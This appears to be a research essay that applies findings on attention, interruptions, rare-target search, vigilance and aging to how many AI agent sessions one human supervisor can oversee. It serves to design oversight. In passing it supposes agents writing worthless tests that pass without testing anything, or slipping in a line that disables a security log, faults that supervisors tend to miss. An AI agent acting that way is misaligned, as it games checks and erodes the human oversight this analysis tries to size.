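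People do even worse when the objects look identical. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), Pylyshyn gave each target a number or a distinctive starting corner and found that people were poor at recalling which was which, even for targets they had tracked successfully. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this was partly because people swapped targets that passed close to each other. A supervisor may similarly confuse two agent sessions working on similar bugs in the same code, though these experiments can't show how often.

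One explanation is that people have to keep refreshing the link between an object's identity and its position. In a later model by Oksama and Hyönä, which Hudson and colleagues describe, people shift their attention from one target to the next to refresh these links, and a link decays if they take too long to return to it. With more targets, each one waits longer. This is similar to an agent's neglect time, except that the supervisor's knowledge runs out.

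Hudson and colleagues found that people tracked four identities slightly better when the targets were split between the two sides of the screen than when all four were on one side. In their first experiment, people got 61% of trials right with the targets split and 54% with them on one side. Splitting the targets should not have helped if people refreshed identities strictly one at a time from a single resource. With only two targets, people got 77% of trials right, so following four identities was clearly harder than following two, wherever the targets were.

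In Howard and Holcombe (2008), *Tracking the changing features of multiple objects*, participants followed objects that constantly changed their orientation, stripe spacing, or position, and then reported the last state of one of them. As the number of objects increased, the reports became less precise and lagged further behind the object's actual last state. A supervisor of many sessions would have the same trouble on a longer time scale, since what they know about a session is at least as old as their last look at it.

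Jiang and colleagues report current estimates of three or four objects when people follow them as a set, and one or two when they must also remember each one's identity. The lower figure also applies when people must remember an object's history, such as whether it has changed colour or direction. Such history is closer to what a supervisor needs to know about an agent.

Working memory, the temporary store in which people hold and manipulate information, has a similar limit. The psychologist Nelson Cowan's widely cited estimate is three to five items. Crowe and colleagues explain that here too, researchers disagree about whether there is a fixed number of slots or whether complex items take up more room. The tracking and memory limits overlap only partly. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people remembered about half an item less for each additional target they tracked at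 the same time.

A supervisor may have to remember each session's purpose, its progress and what might go wrong with it. If those count as three separate items, a capacity of three to five items covers one session and part of a second. People can combine familiar facts into a single item, so someone who knows the code and planned the tasks should manage more, but it would still be optimistic to read Cowan's estimate as three to five sessions.

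### From moving dots to agent sessions

Agent sessions are easier to track than moving crosses in one important respect, because a supervisor who loses track of a session can find it again. Its name is still on the window, and a supervisor who can't remember what it was doing can spend a minute reading the record. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about charts: people can inspect a static one repeatedly, while an animation keeps changing. Supervisors can also move their eyes, which participants in the original experiment could not.

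Consistent labels should also help. Pinto, Howe and colleagues (2010) found in *The more often you see an object, the easier it becomes* that people tracked objects more easily when the same ones appeared repeatedly. The benefit shrank when the objects' identities were hidden during the movement. Giving the same kind of job the same name and place on the screen every day might have a similar effect, provided the name stays visible.

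An agent's mistakes are much harder to notice than the changes participants had to detect. A participant following several positions at once only had to see that a cross had turned into a square. To see that an agent has misread a requirement, a supervisor has to read what it wrote, remember the requirement and compare them, and people can't read several windows at once.

At the reading speeds given earlier, someone who reads a single session without a break sees at most about 15% of its output. Someone who splits that time evenly among four sessions, all producing text, sees less than 4% of each. A supervisor could easily see that all four were active and still know almost nothing about what they were doing.

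Supervisors also have to think about sessions they aren't looking at. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* reports nine experiments with 313 people, who had to imagine objects continuing to move. They estimated the path of one imagined object quite well, but their behaviour changed substantially with two. Predicting what an agent will do next is a very different task, but if anything it seems harder, because an agent can change its plan.

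Another experiment suggests that a person may not need to track everything to keep it under control. Thornton, Bülthoff and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Multiple Object Tracking (iMOT)*, gave people a touchscreen game in which they had to prevent collisions between moving discs and could redirect any disc by touching it. At the same speed and with the same display, people could control 6.6 discs on average but track only 4.0. At half that speed, a different group could control 8.4.

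A player only needs to see which two discs are about to meet and separate them, not remember where each disc started. The player can also make room in advance so that fewer emergencies arise. If agents' problems were equally visible, a supervisor could probably handle more sessions than they could follow. Some problems are that visible, such as an error message or a session that has stopped with a question. But a session writing worthless tests would show no similar sign of trouble.

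Trials in the tracking experiments also last only seconds, and participants had nothing else to do. Every trial in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiment included a flash on a target. Oksama and Hyönä found that tracking got worse with time even within this kind of task. Supervisors watch for hours, and real problems may be rare.

A reasonable first guess is that a person can monitor about four live sessions for simple visible changes without alerts, though the display could make this easier or harder. If every session changed its status once an hour, a person could probably watch more than four, much as people can track more objects when they move slowly. If the supervisor also has to know what each session is doing and how it got there, the experiments on identity and history suggest a limit of one or two. Reading speed may lower that further.

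The queueing example also gave four, but this is a coincidence and supports neither figure. The queueing result changed with the assumed lengths of runs and interactions, even though human attention stayed the same.

Tracking limits have little bearing on answering on request, because the supervisor doesn't have to follow the sessions between calls. A supervisor could have a dozen open, forget most of them and still answer each question well after rereading the record. Forgetting does make calls longer, though. Suppose a call takes 3 minutes if the supervisor remembers the session and 4 if they have to reread the record first. With 12-minute runs, forgetting lowers the fan-out from 5 to 4. A supervisor who skips the rereading keeps the fan-out at 5 but answers from memory, which may be out of date or belong to a different session.

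## Distraction, interruptions and rare failures in laboratory tasks

A supervisor rereading one session's record may be interrupted by a message from another. Such distractions and interruptions come from other open sessions, so they increase with the supervision ratio. But even with a single session, a person can overlook a fault because faults are rare, lose concentration after a while, or miss a problem of an unexpected kind. Adding sessions may make these failures worse.

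### Messages from other sessions

Psychologists often study distraction with a flanker task, in which people respond to a target letter while trying to ignore another letter, the flanker, next to it. *Sugar ingestion and dichotic listening* describes a version by Lavie, Hirst, de Fockert and Viding in which participants pressed 0 for a z and 2 for an x as quickly as they could. The flanker sometimes agreed with the target, such as a capital X above an x, and sometimes conflicted with it, such as a capital X above a z. A conflicting flanker slowed responses when the target stood alone, so people must have read the letter they were trying to ignore. It no longer slowed them when the target was one of six letters.

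Lavie's load theory explains this by proposing that people have limited perceptual capacity and always use all of it, even on irrelevant items. A single letter leaves spare capacity, which goes to processing the flanker, while searching through six letters leaves none. Asking for a more complex judgement about the same number of items also raises perceptual load and, according to *Blinded by the load*, reduces distraction.

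Filling people's working memory has the opposite effect. In several experiments that *Beyond perceptual load and dilution* reviews, people did the flanker task while remembering either one digit or six, and conflicting flankers slowed them more when they had six to remember. Lavie's theory is that people need working memory to keep track of what is relevant, so filling it makes them worse at ignoring the rest. Other researchers found a similar increase in interference from distracting faces or arrows, though it was not statistically significant in one experiment with faces.

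Both effects could apply to a supervisor who is reading a dense code change while other sessions send messages. The reading may take up so much capacity that the supervisor hardly notices the messages. That protects the reading, but the supervisor may also miss an urgent message, much as the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues missed requests and errors while absorbed in another window. Also trying to remember what three other sessions are doing should make the messages harder to ignore, and each added session brings more messages and more to remember. The supervisor's age and the design of the alerts will also affect how distracting a message is.

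It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, because perceptual load has no measure independent of the experiment. *Extending the study of visual attention to a multisensory world* notes that researchers have struggled to get beyond an operational definition, in which load is whatever they increased by, for example, adding letters. If a display fails to prevent distraction, anyone can say afterwards that its load was low. Some researchers suspect that demanding displays reduce distraction just by narrowing the area people attend to, while *Low level perceptual, not attentional, processes modulate distractor interference* attributes the effect to more basic perceptual processes. Nobody can tell in advance whether a code change has a high enough load to keep the person reading it from noticing a message.

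### Returning to an interrupted session

Even a message that takes a few seconds to dismiss can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a repeating task with seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL, in order. At U, the student decided whether a character was underlined or italic, at N whether a letter was near or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the student was interrupted and had to type a few characters before going on.

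In an experiment by Altmann and colleagues, interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds raised the share of steps that students did out of order from 1.8% to 5.8%. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about the time a single step took, raised it from 2.0% to 4.3%. The share rose only for the first step after an interruption. But the researchers judged each step by the one before it, so they counted only one error when a student resumed in the wrong place and carried on from there. Students made no more mistakes within the steps than usual. They took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.7 on the first step after the longer interruptions, and did not slow down measurably after the shorter ones.

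A supervisor working through a list of checks on an agent's code could likewise skip one after dismissing a message. Longer interruptions seem to cause more errors. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, which used a similar task, people resumed at the wrong step 22.3% of the time after long interruptions and 6.8% after short ones.

In most earlier experiments on interruptions, by contrast, people took longer to resume but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the displays in many of those experiments contained more information that people could use to work out where they had been. An agent's record also contains such information, so a supervisor who rereads it may lose more time than accuracy. Interruptions may do little harm to some decisions. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that interruptions did not make people's choices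 worse overall, apparently because people remembered part of what they had learned beforehand.

Switching from one kind of work to another can hurt performance even when nothing interrupts. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, people did short sequences of three subtasks. Without interruptions, they responded wrongly in 4.8% of cases when the third subtask differed from the second, and in 3.2% when it was the same. The difference is small and only just passed a lenient statistical test. For a supervisor, having to recall what a session was doing probably hurts performance much more than the switch itself.

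Additional sessions also make interruptions more frequent. In the queueing example, a supervisor with two sessions gets an average of 0.2 new calls during each 3-minute interaction, and a supervisor with five gets 0.7.

People get used to frequent interruptions, but they work more slowly when nothing interrupts them. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) interrupted some people 24 times and others up to 214 times as they repeated a five-step task. Those interrupted most resumed at the wrong step only 4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for those interrupted least, and took 1.7 seconds over the first step after an interruption instead of 2.3. But on uninterrupted steps, those interrupted most took about 1.5 seconds a step, compared with 1.0 for those interrupted least.

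When Radović and colleagues then compared the groups after equal practice, the faster resumption disappeared, but the better accuracy and slower uninterrupted work remained. They think people who expect interruptions keep preparing for them, which slows their work when none comes. A supervisor of many sessions might therefore get better at resuming each one but read more slowly between interruptions. Earlier research conflicts on whether frequent interruptions do harm overall. Radović and colleagues cite an observational study in which the chance of a medication error rose with each additional interruption.

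The fan-out formula treats interaction time as fixed, but these experiments support Olsen and Goodrich's expectation that it rises as one person handles more agents. With more sessions, each one waits longer between visits, and the supervisor handles more unrelated material in the meantime. Say that dealing with a session takes 2 minutes if the supervisor has just been working on it, plus 15 seconds of recall for every other session handled since:

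- interaction time = 2 + 0.25 × (open sessions − 1) minutes

With 12-minute runs, this gives:

| Open sessions | Interaction time | Fan-out calculated from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 min | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 min | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 min | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 min | 4.4 |

Timing a supervisor with one session would give a ceiling of seven. With seven sessions open, however, each interaction takes so long that the supervisor can keep only four going. At five, the number of sessions open equals the number the supervisor can keep going. The 15 seconds is only an illustration, but if recall takes any extra time at all, a test with a single session will overestimate the ceiling.

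### Why people miss rare faults

A supervisor with one session and no interruptions can still miss a fault because nearly everything they check is sound. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

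Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), got much the same result with a different task. Twenty young adults searched, with no time limit, for a tool such as a hammer among blurred pictures of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. The ten who worked under the usual rules missed 10% of tools when half the displays had one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did.

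The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their misses fell to 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. The option to reverse an answer helps only with fast decisions. Their participants took less than 3 seconds a display, whereas radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that such slips explain many of the radiologists' misses. A button to withdraw an approval would help a supervisor who clicks through permission requests, but probably not one who reads a code change for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong.

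Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two things that can cause misses. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from other items, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before answering "present". In the standard calculation, z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations:

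- sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A person with a sensitivity of 3 might miss 7% of targets and raise a false alarm on 6.4% of the other items. If that person becomes more cautious about saying "present" and misses 30% of targets, false alarms fall to 0.7%, and sensitivity is still 3. The person can tell a faulty item from a sound one as well as before, but wants more evidence before calling an item faulty.

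Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional searchers were no less prone to the shift than novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because some studies with weak results were never published, so the true average could be lower.

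The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. With rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the effect in jobs that lack immediate feedback. Supervising agents may be closer to the laboratory tasks, because a developer who accepts a change often sees it run correctly a moment later.

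Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, target rarity added little to predictions of accuracy once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

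Dewis and colleagues did not conclude that mind wandering alone explains why people miss rare targets, because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well and two decades of research point to other causes too. They also could not control when people's minds wandered. Still, their result complicates the idea that these misses come from answering too fast, since people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to decide correctly that a display had no target.

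The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback raised detection, and it also increased false alarms.

A newer method is to insert single test trials with known targets into the work and tell people afterwards how they did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that this reduced misses when people searched for a T. When they searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit was greatest for whichever letter appeared more often in the test trials. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its title that inserted test cases gave no better sensitivity than having each image screened twice.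 Planting faults in agents' work might therefore help supervisors find faults of the planted kind but do little for other kinds. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports some success with giving people false feedback on their performance, but a supervisor who found out would have reason to distrust all later feedback.

### Concentration over time

Searchers in these experiments could look at each picture for as long as they wanted. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with vigilance tasks, in which the signal is brief and the person has to be paying attention when it appears. Reviewing an agent's finished work is more like a search, while watching an agent live is more like a vigilance task.

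Norman Mackworth began studying vigilance during the Second World War, when he saw that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched. In his best-known laboratory task, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. *Underload on the Road*, on partially automated driving, reports that this decline in detection, called the vigilance decrement, mostly happens in the first 15 minutes and that performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. Most of a supervisor's decline could therefore happen in the first 20 minutes of an hour-long agent run.

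Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Overload theorists think watching for a faint or rare signal uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. If so, a more demanding task should produce a steeper decline. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell more when people also had to use spatial working memory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports that lack of sleep seems to worsen the effect of high demands.

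Underload theorists attribute the decline to boredom. They argue that people stop thinking about an undemanding task and respond automatically, so an easier task should worsen the decline. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* also cites evidence for this view, including a study in which people who described themselves as more mindless did worse when targets were infrequent.

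The two theories predict opposite effects from adding sessions. If overload causes the decline in detection, each additional session should make detection fall faster. If boredom causes it, a person watching one agent that rarely makes a mistake might do better with a second agent to watch. Both theories could be right, with boredom reducing detection at low workloads and overload reducing it at high ones.

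Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, ran two experiments in which a total of 123 participants followed a target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. The timing of the decline differed between measures and depended on how fast the signals came. Rann and Almor found some support for both theories, and for a third, that people move their effort to whatever seems most worthwhile. A supervisor might do that deliberately by neglecting a session that has given no trouble for an hour, which would usually be sensible but would give a silent fault in that session more time to do damage.

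### Failures of an unexpected kind

People can look straight at something and fail to see it because their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes between basketball players in a video, and many don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. They would easily see the gorilla if they were told to look for it.

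A supervisor checking whether an agent's code calculates refunds correctly could similarly read past a line that switches off a security log, even when overseeing only one session. Working hard on the expected problems may make this more likely. After several difficult searches, people can overlook an item that would normally stand out, apparently because they have narrowed their attention.

Warning people about a problem helps less if it hardly ever occurs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the research paper on the game, is based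 on millions of trials.

Problems that are fairly common as a group can include kinds that are extremely rare. Breast cancer appears in about 0.5% of screening mammograms, for instance, but one sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. Agents can also fail in many ways. If 2% of an agent's tasks go wrong in 40 equally common ways, each kind of failure turns up in one task in 2,000. The supervisor would see failures fairly regularly but get almost no practice with any one kind.

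### When the miss rate matters more than the number of sessions

The number of problems that get past a supervisor depends on three quantities:

- undetected failures = tasks checked × share with a real fault × miss rate

A supervisor with four sessions, each completing five tasks a day, would check 1,000 tasks over 50 working days. If 1% are faulty, there are 10 faults to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured miss rates of 7% for common targets and 30% for rare ones. The supervisor would miss an average of 0.7 faults at the first rate and three at the second.

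| Sessions | Faulty tasks in 50 days | Undetected at 7% missed | Undetected at 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 20 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

A supervisor who missed 30% of faults across four sessions would let through about as many as one who missed 7% across 17 sessions. Both rates come from people searching pictures for a few seconds, and people checking agents' work could miss a much larger share. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left 61% of the silent defects unfixed. At that rate, about six of the ten faults from four sessions would get through.

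Reliable agents are still an advantage. If half of the 1,000 tasks were faulty and the supervisor missed 7% of the faults, 35 would get through, compared with three if 1% were faulty and the supervisor missed 30%. Faults are 50 times rarer in the second case, but undetected faults are only about 12 times rarer.

The table's figures also depend on the miss rate staying the same as sessions are added. If going from four sessions to eight made the supervisor hurry and miss 45% of faults instead of 30%, undetected faults would triple from three to nine. Three of the six additional undetected faults would come from doubling the sessions, and the other three from the hurried checking.

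Whether a second check helps depends on why the first one failed. *Errors in visual search* found that when targets are clearly visible, people miss them almost at random. If two people independently checked everything and each missed 30% of faults, only 9% would get past both. But when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together, they did no better, so the second check may have to be separate. *Errors in visual search* also found that when targets are hard to see, people are more likely to miss the same ones repeatedly. A supervisor who doesn't know that a test can pass without testing anything will probably miss such tests on a second reading too.

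## How age changes the capacity to supervise

Most participants in the tracking and interruption experiments were students or other young adults, while someone supervising agents may be 25 or 60. The evidence on age comes mainly from laboratory tasks and from jobs such as air traffic control, and it doesn't show a uniform decline.

### Tracking fewer objects, or slower ones

*Age-Related Differences in Multiple-Object Tracking* (Trick, Perl and Sethi, 2005) compared how well young adults (average age 19) and older adults (average age 73) followed one to four targets among ten moving items. The young adults could track about four targets and the older adults about three. Everyone reported every target correctly when the items stayed still, so the older adults had trouble only when the items moved. Nobody had to follow more than four targets, so the true gap may be larger than one item.

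A count like this also depends on the speed the experimenters choose. Suppose a younger person can follow four objects at up to 10 centimetres a second and an older person can do so at up to 7. In a test at 9 centimetres a second, the older person would seem unable to track four objects, but at 5 the two would do equally well.

Legault, Allard and Faubert (2013), in *Healthy Older Observers Show Equivalent Perceptual-Cognitive Training Benefits to Young Adults*, measured the top speed at which people could track several moving balls. In each trial, nine balls moved around a virtual cube for ten seconds, and participants then named the three or four that had turned red at the start. If they named them all correctly, the balls moved about 12% faster on the next trial. If they missed any, the balls slowed by the same proportion. The speed settled where a person succeeded about half the time.

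The analysis covered ten adults aged 22 to 34 and nine from a group aged 61 to 74, leaving out a tenth older person who could not track even three balls at very low speeds. All nine older adults could track four balls, but at lower speeds than the younger adults. Adding the fourth ball also reduced the older group's tracking speed more. The drop was about 2.7 times its standard deviation between people in the older group and 1.1 times in the younger. At the slow starting speed, the two groups were almost equally accurate with four balls, at 89% and 90% of trials.

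An older supervisor might therefore watch as many sessions as a younger one when the sessions change slowly, but fall behind when several change at once. *Electrophysiological Advances on Multiple Object Processing in Aging* describes a similar pattern in other tasks, where older people did as well as younger ones with two inputs and worse only with larger sets. Legault and colleagues also cite work in which older people did worse when they had to track for longer.

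The decline seems to start long before retirement. Wiegand, Utochkin and colleagues (2026), in *A common signal-strength factor limits awareness and precise knowledge*, tested people aged 18 to 76 and found that both exact and rough knowledge of where each object was declined steadily with age. If the one-item difference found by Trick and colleagues also builds up steadily, people lose about 0.2 items a decade, so a 55-year-old can track about 0.4 fewer items than a 35-year-old. That is small compared with the range of two to six items that Oksama and Hyönä found between individuals.

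Practice can make up for much of the age difference in tracking speed. Legault and colleagues had 20 younger and 20 older adults practise tracking three targets for half an hour a week. Both groups had improved by the fifth week, and their gains did not differ significantly. By then the older adults could track at about the speed the younger ones had managed in their first session and still seemed to be improving, but the younger adults were still ahead.

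It is less clear what else this training improves. In an earlier study by Legault and Faubert, older people who trained on tracking got better at judging which way a simulated person was walking, while those who trained on another visual task did not. But that skill still involves judging movement. Reading an agent's record to find out why it changed a test is a very different skill, and tracking practice may not improve it.

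### Distraction and switching

The psychologists Hasher and Zacks proposed that people get worse at suppressing irrelevant information as they age. If they are right, messages from other sessions should distract older supervisors more. Guay and Boller (2025), in *Inhibitory Control in Aging*, reviewed 22 studies of the flanker task. Older people responded more slowly, particularly when the items surrounding the target conflicted with it.

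Some of that extra delay may just reflect slower responses in general. If a young adult takes 600 milliseconds without a conflict and 700 with one, someone who takes 1.5 times as long to do everything needs 900 and 1,050. The conflict then adds 150 milliseconds instead of 100, although it lengthens the response by the same 17%. Guay and Boller think slowing explains part of the difference they found.

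Other results conflict more directly. *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging* found that conflicting information affected young adults more than it did people over 60. But *Age-related differences in information, but not task control* reports that older adults had more trouble with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, which may spell a different colour. The difficulty in that study did not extend to every kind of control the researchers measured. Older adults therefore seem unlikely to have a general problem suppressing distractions.

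Aging may still make it harder to track targets among distractors. Holcombe, Tuladhar and colleagues (2026), in *Aging and Visual Attention*, gave people a tracking task with widely spaced objects, so that distractors could not interfere just by being close to a target. Older adults still did substantially worse than undergraduates, although the two groups scored similarly on a reasoning test. The researchers suspect that distracting items stay active for longer in older people's minds. They also reanalysed a large 2022 study, which had found that the ability to shift attention improves with age into the seventies, and traced that finding to a coding error.

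In studies of task switching, it matters which cost researchers measure. *Cognitive flexibility in aging* explains the two usual measures. Suppose people sometimes judge whether a number is odd and sometimes whether a letter is a vowel. The local cost is the extra time they take when the task has just changed, compared with when it repeats. The global cost is the extra time they take on a repeated task when the other task could come up at any moment, compared with when they are doing only one task.

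Age seems to raise the global cost more than the local one. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* suggests this may be partly because people have to keep two sets of rules in memory. *The effect of age on task switching* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that older people were slower overall, but one of its two methods showed no additional impairment in switching itself. The other method showed widely varying results and probable publication bias.

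If this applies to agents, an older supervisor's performance would suffer mainly from having different kinds of work open at once, rather than from each switch between windows. Five sessions that all fix similar bugs might then suit an older supervisor better than five unrelated ones, although similar sessions are also easier to confuse.

### Slower but often more careful

Approving an agent's permission requests is much like a laboratory test called the Sustained Attention to Response Task. In the standard version, digits appear one after another, and people press a key for each one except 3, which makes up about 11% of the digits. Pressing soon becomes a habit, which makes it hard to stop in time when a 3 appears. A supervisor who has approved 20 harmless commands faces a similar problem when the next one would delete a database.

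Older people do rather well on this test. *Age differences in sustained attention tasks* (Vallesi, Tronelli et al., 2021) combined 12 studies with 832 younger adults (average age 23) and 690 older adults (average age 68). The older adults were slower by one standard deviation but better at withholding the key press by 0.59 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older adult would be slower than a randomly chosen younger one about 76% of the time, and more accurate about 66% of the time.

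Older adults' advantage in accuracy varied a lot between studies, and Vallesi and colleagues calculate that a new study could well find the opposite. Older adults also slowed down more after making a mistake. They may prefer to be careful, and *Age differences in motivation drive performance* raises the possibility that the difference reflects chosen strategy more than ability. In some studies, older people's minds also wandered less during the test. This could help a supervisor, since Dewis and colleagues found that people missed more targets when their minds had wandered.

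It is unclear whether older people also maintain their performance better over a long shift. Vallesi and colleagues found too few studies on this question to combine, and most of the tests they reviewed lasted less than half an hour. *The association between cardiovascular fitness and sustained attention in the elderly* cites research in which older adults' performance declined less over time, but calls the overall evidence inconsistent. Comparing people in their twenties with people in their late sixties also leaves out most working supervisors.

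### What experience makes up for

Air traffic controllers supervise many aircraft at once, and they know their work far better than volunteers know a laboratory task. In a study described in the University of Illinois' *Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks*, psychologists Art Kramer and Ashley Nunes tested Canadian controllers and people in other occupations, comparing participants aged 53 to 64 with those aged 20 to 27.

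The older controllers were slower than younger people on simple memory and decision tasks, much like others their age. On simulated air traffic control, they did as well as the young controllers, while older people without the experience did significantly worse than younger ones. Kramer attributes this to decades of knowledge, which make up for a weaker memory and slower reactions. Nunes had likewise found in a 2006 dissertation, *Assessing the Degree to Which Domain Specific Experience Can Offset Age-Related Decline*, that experience did little to preserve basic abilities and helped more on complex tasks.

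Some of this apparent expertise may come from selection. *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies* (Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues, 2016) found that trainee controllers were better than university students at managing several tasks and ignoring distractions, but that they were better before the training too. Selection alone can't explain why older controllers kept up with younger ones, since both groups had passed it. But controllers whose performance declined may have left the job early, which would make the remaining older ones look better.

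A larger American study, *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Chronological Age and Indicators* (Heil, 1999), tested 828 working air traffic controllers, who watched simulated traffic and had 25 seconds to answer each multiple-choice question about it. Average scores rose with age to 193 among those aged 38 to 43, then fell to 179 among those aged 50 or more, a drop of about one standard deviation. Ratings by colleagues and supervisors peaked at ages 44 to 49 before falling.

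Only 30 of Heil's controllers were 50 or older, and they may have been unusual. The United States does not hire controllers over 30, so nearly all of them must have joined before the 1981 strike, after which the government fired 11,000 controllers. The test's time limit put slower people at a disadvantage. The test also did not use the controllers' own sectors, so they could not benefit from knowing the airspace. Heil's result is therefore weak evidence about older people doing familiar work, but it suggests that experience may help less in unfamiliar settings.

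Pilots also seem to gain only limited protection from experience. In *Cognition and Flight Performance in Older Pilots*, Hardy and Parasuraman (1997) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that flying experience does not alter the age-related decline in pilots' mental abilities, except possibly in dividing time between tasks. Age differences in flying showed up most in a secondary task, communicating with air traffic control. By analogy, an older supervisor might review one session well but respond less well to messages from the others.

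The age difference in performance can be very large among people without relevant experience. Prevratil, Charness and Boot (2024) taught a demanding video game to 24 people with an average age of 71 and 28 with an average age of 19 (*Exploring Deliberate Practice to Reduce Age-Related Performance Differences in a Complex Task*). The older group scored 1.45 standard deviations lower, partly because of habits that training might change, such as holding the controls down for too long.

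Nobody has decades of experience supervising AI agents, but an older programmer has spent years reading other people's code and knows how it tends to fail. That knowledge should help in judging an agent's work, though it probably helps less with keeping up with six unfamiliar sessions at once.

### Relying on software to find problems

In screened oversight, the supervisor's detection rate depends partly on how they use the software's warnings. *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* describes an experiment in which 45 young and 45 older adults searched simulated X-ray images of luggage. Some had an automated aid that caught 90% of the targets and raised a false alarm on 25% of the other bags. The aid made only the younger adults better at telling bags with targets from bags without them. The older adults apparently underused its advice, even though they rated its reliability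 about the same as the younger adults did.

*Type of automation failure* (2004) also found that older and younger adults trusted automation about equally but relied on it differently, which it attributed to differences in perceived workload. Asking supervisors whether they trust a monitor may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

The direction of the age difference isn't settled, because other experiments have found that older people rely too much on automation, or have found no clear difference in complacency. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* suggests that older adults can adjust their behaviour when using imperfect automation. Supervising agents may be closer to office work than to driving a simulated vehicle or screening luggage. In *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments*, automation improved measures of mental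 workload, and age did not change that effect. A survey based on work scenarios found similar performance at all ages, although younger adults liked automation more.

### From slower work to a lower ratio

None of these studies gives an age adjustment for the supervision ratio, but the fan-out formula shows what one would do. Assume, purely as an illustration, that an older supervisor needs 20% longer for each interaction, or 3.6 minutes instead of 3. With agents that run alone for 12 minutes:

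- fan-out = 12 ÷ 3.6 + 1 = 4.3, instead of 5

If sessions stop at random, four of them would keep this supervisor busy 76% of the time instead of 69%, and the average wait would rise from 2.4 minutes to 3.4. A manager who wants to keep the supervisor busy less than 70% of the time would have to cut the number of sessions from four to three. Dropping a whole session exaggerates the difference, because four sessions were only just under the limit before.

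The calculation also treats the extra time as wasted, but a slower supervisor may catch more errors. In the earlier example, a 3-minute check that missed errors in 5% of runs took an average of 4.5 minutes per run, including repairs. A 3.6-minute check that missed errors in 3% of runs would have the same average. Vallesi and colleagues' results make this trade-off plausible, but their task involved withholding a key press, which is much easier than finding a fault in code.

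### Age limits or individual measurements

The United States makes air traffic controllers retire at 56, while Canada lets them work until 65. An organisation could similarly reduce the number of agent sessions a supervisor oversees once they reach a certain age. Such a rule would cost little to administer, be hard to manipulate, and apply before a decline caused an accident.

Sorting supervisors by age would put many of them in the wrong group. In Vallesi and colleagues' study, reaction times differed by a full standard deviation between people 45 years apart in age. Even with that difference, the older person would be faster in about 24% of random pairs. If people slow at an even rate with age, a 55-year-old would be faster than a 35-year-old in about 38% of pairs. Among Heil's controllers, age accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores and 2% in ratings.

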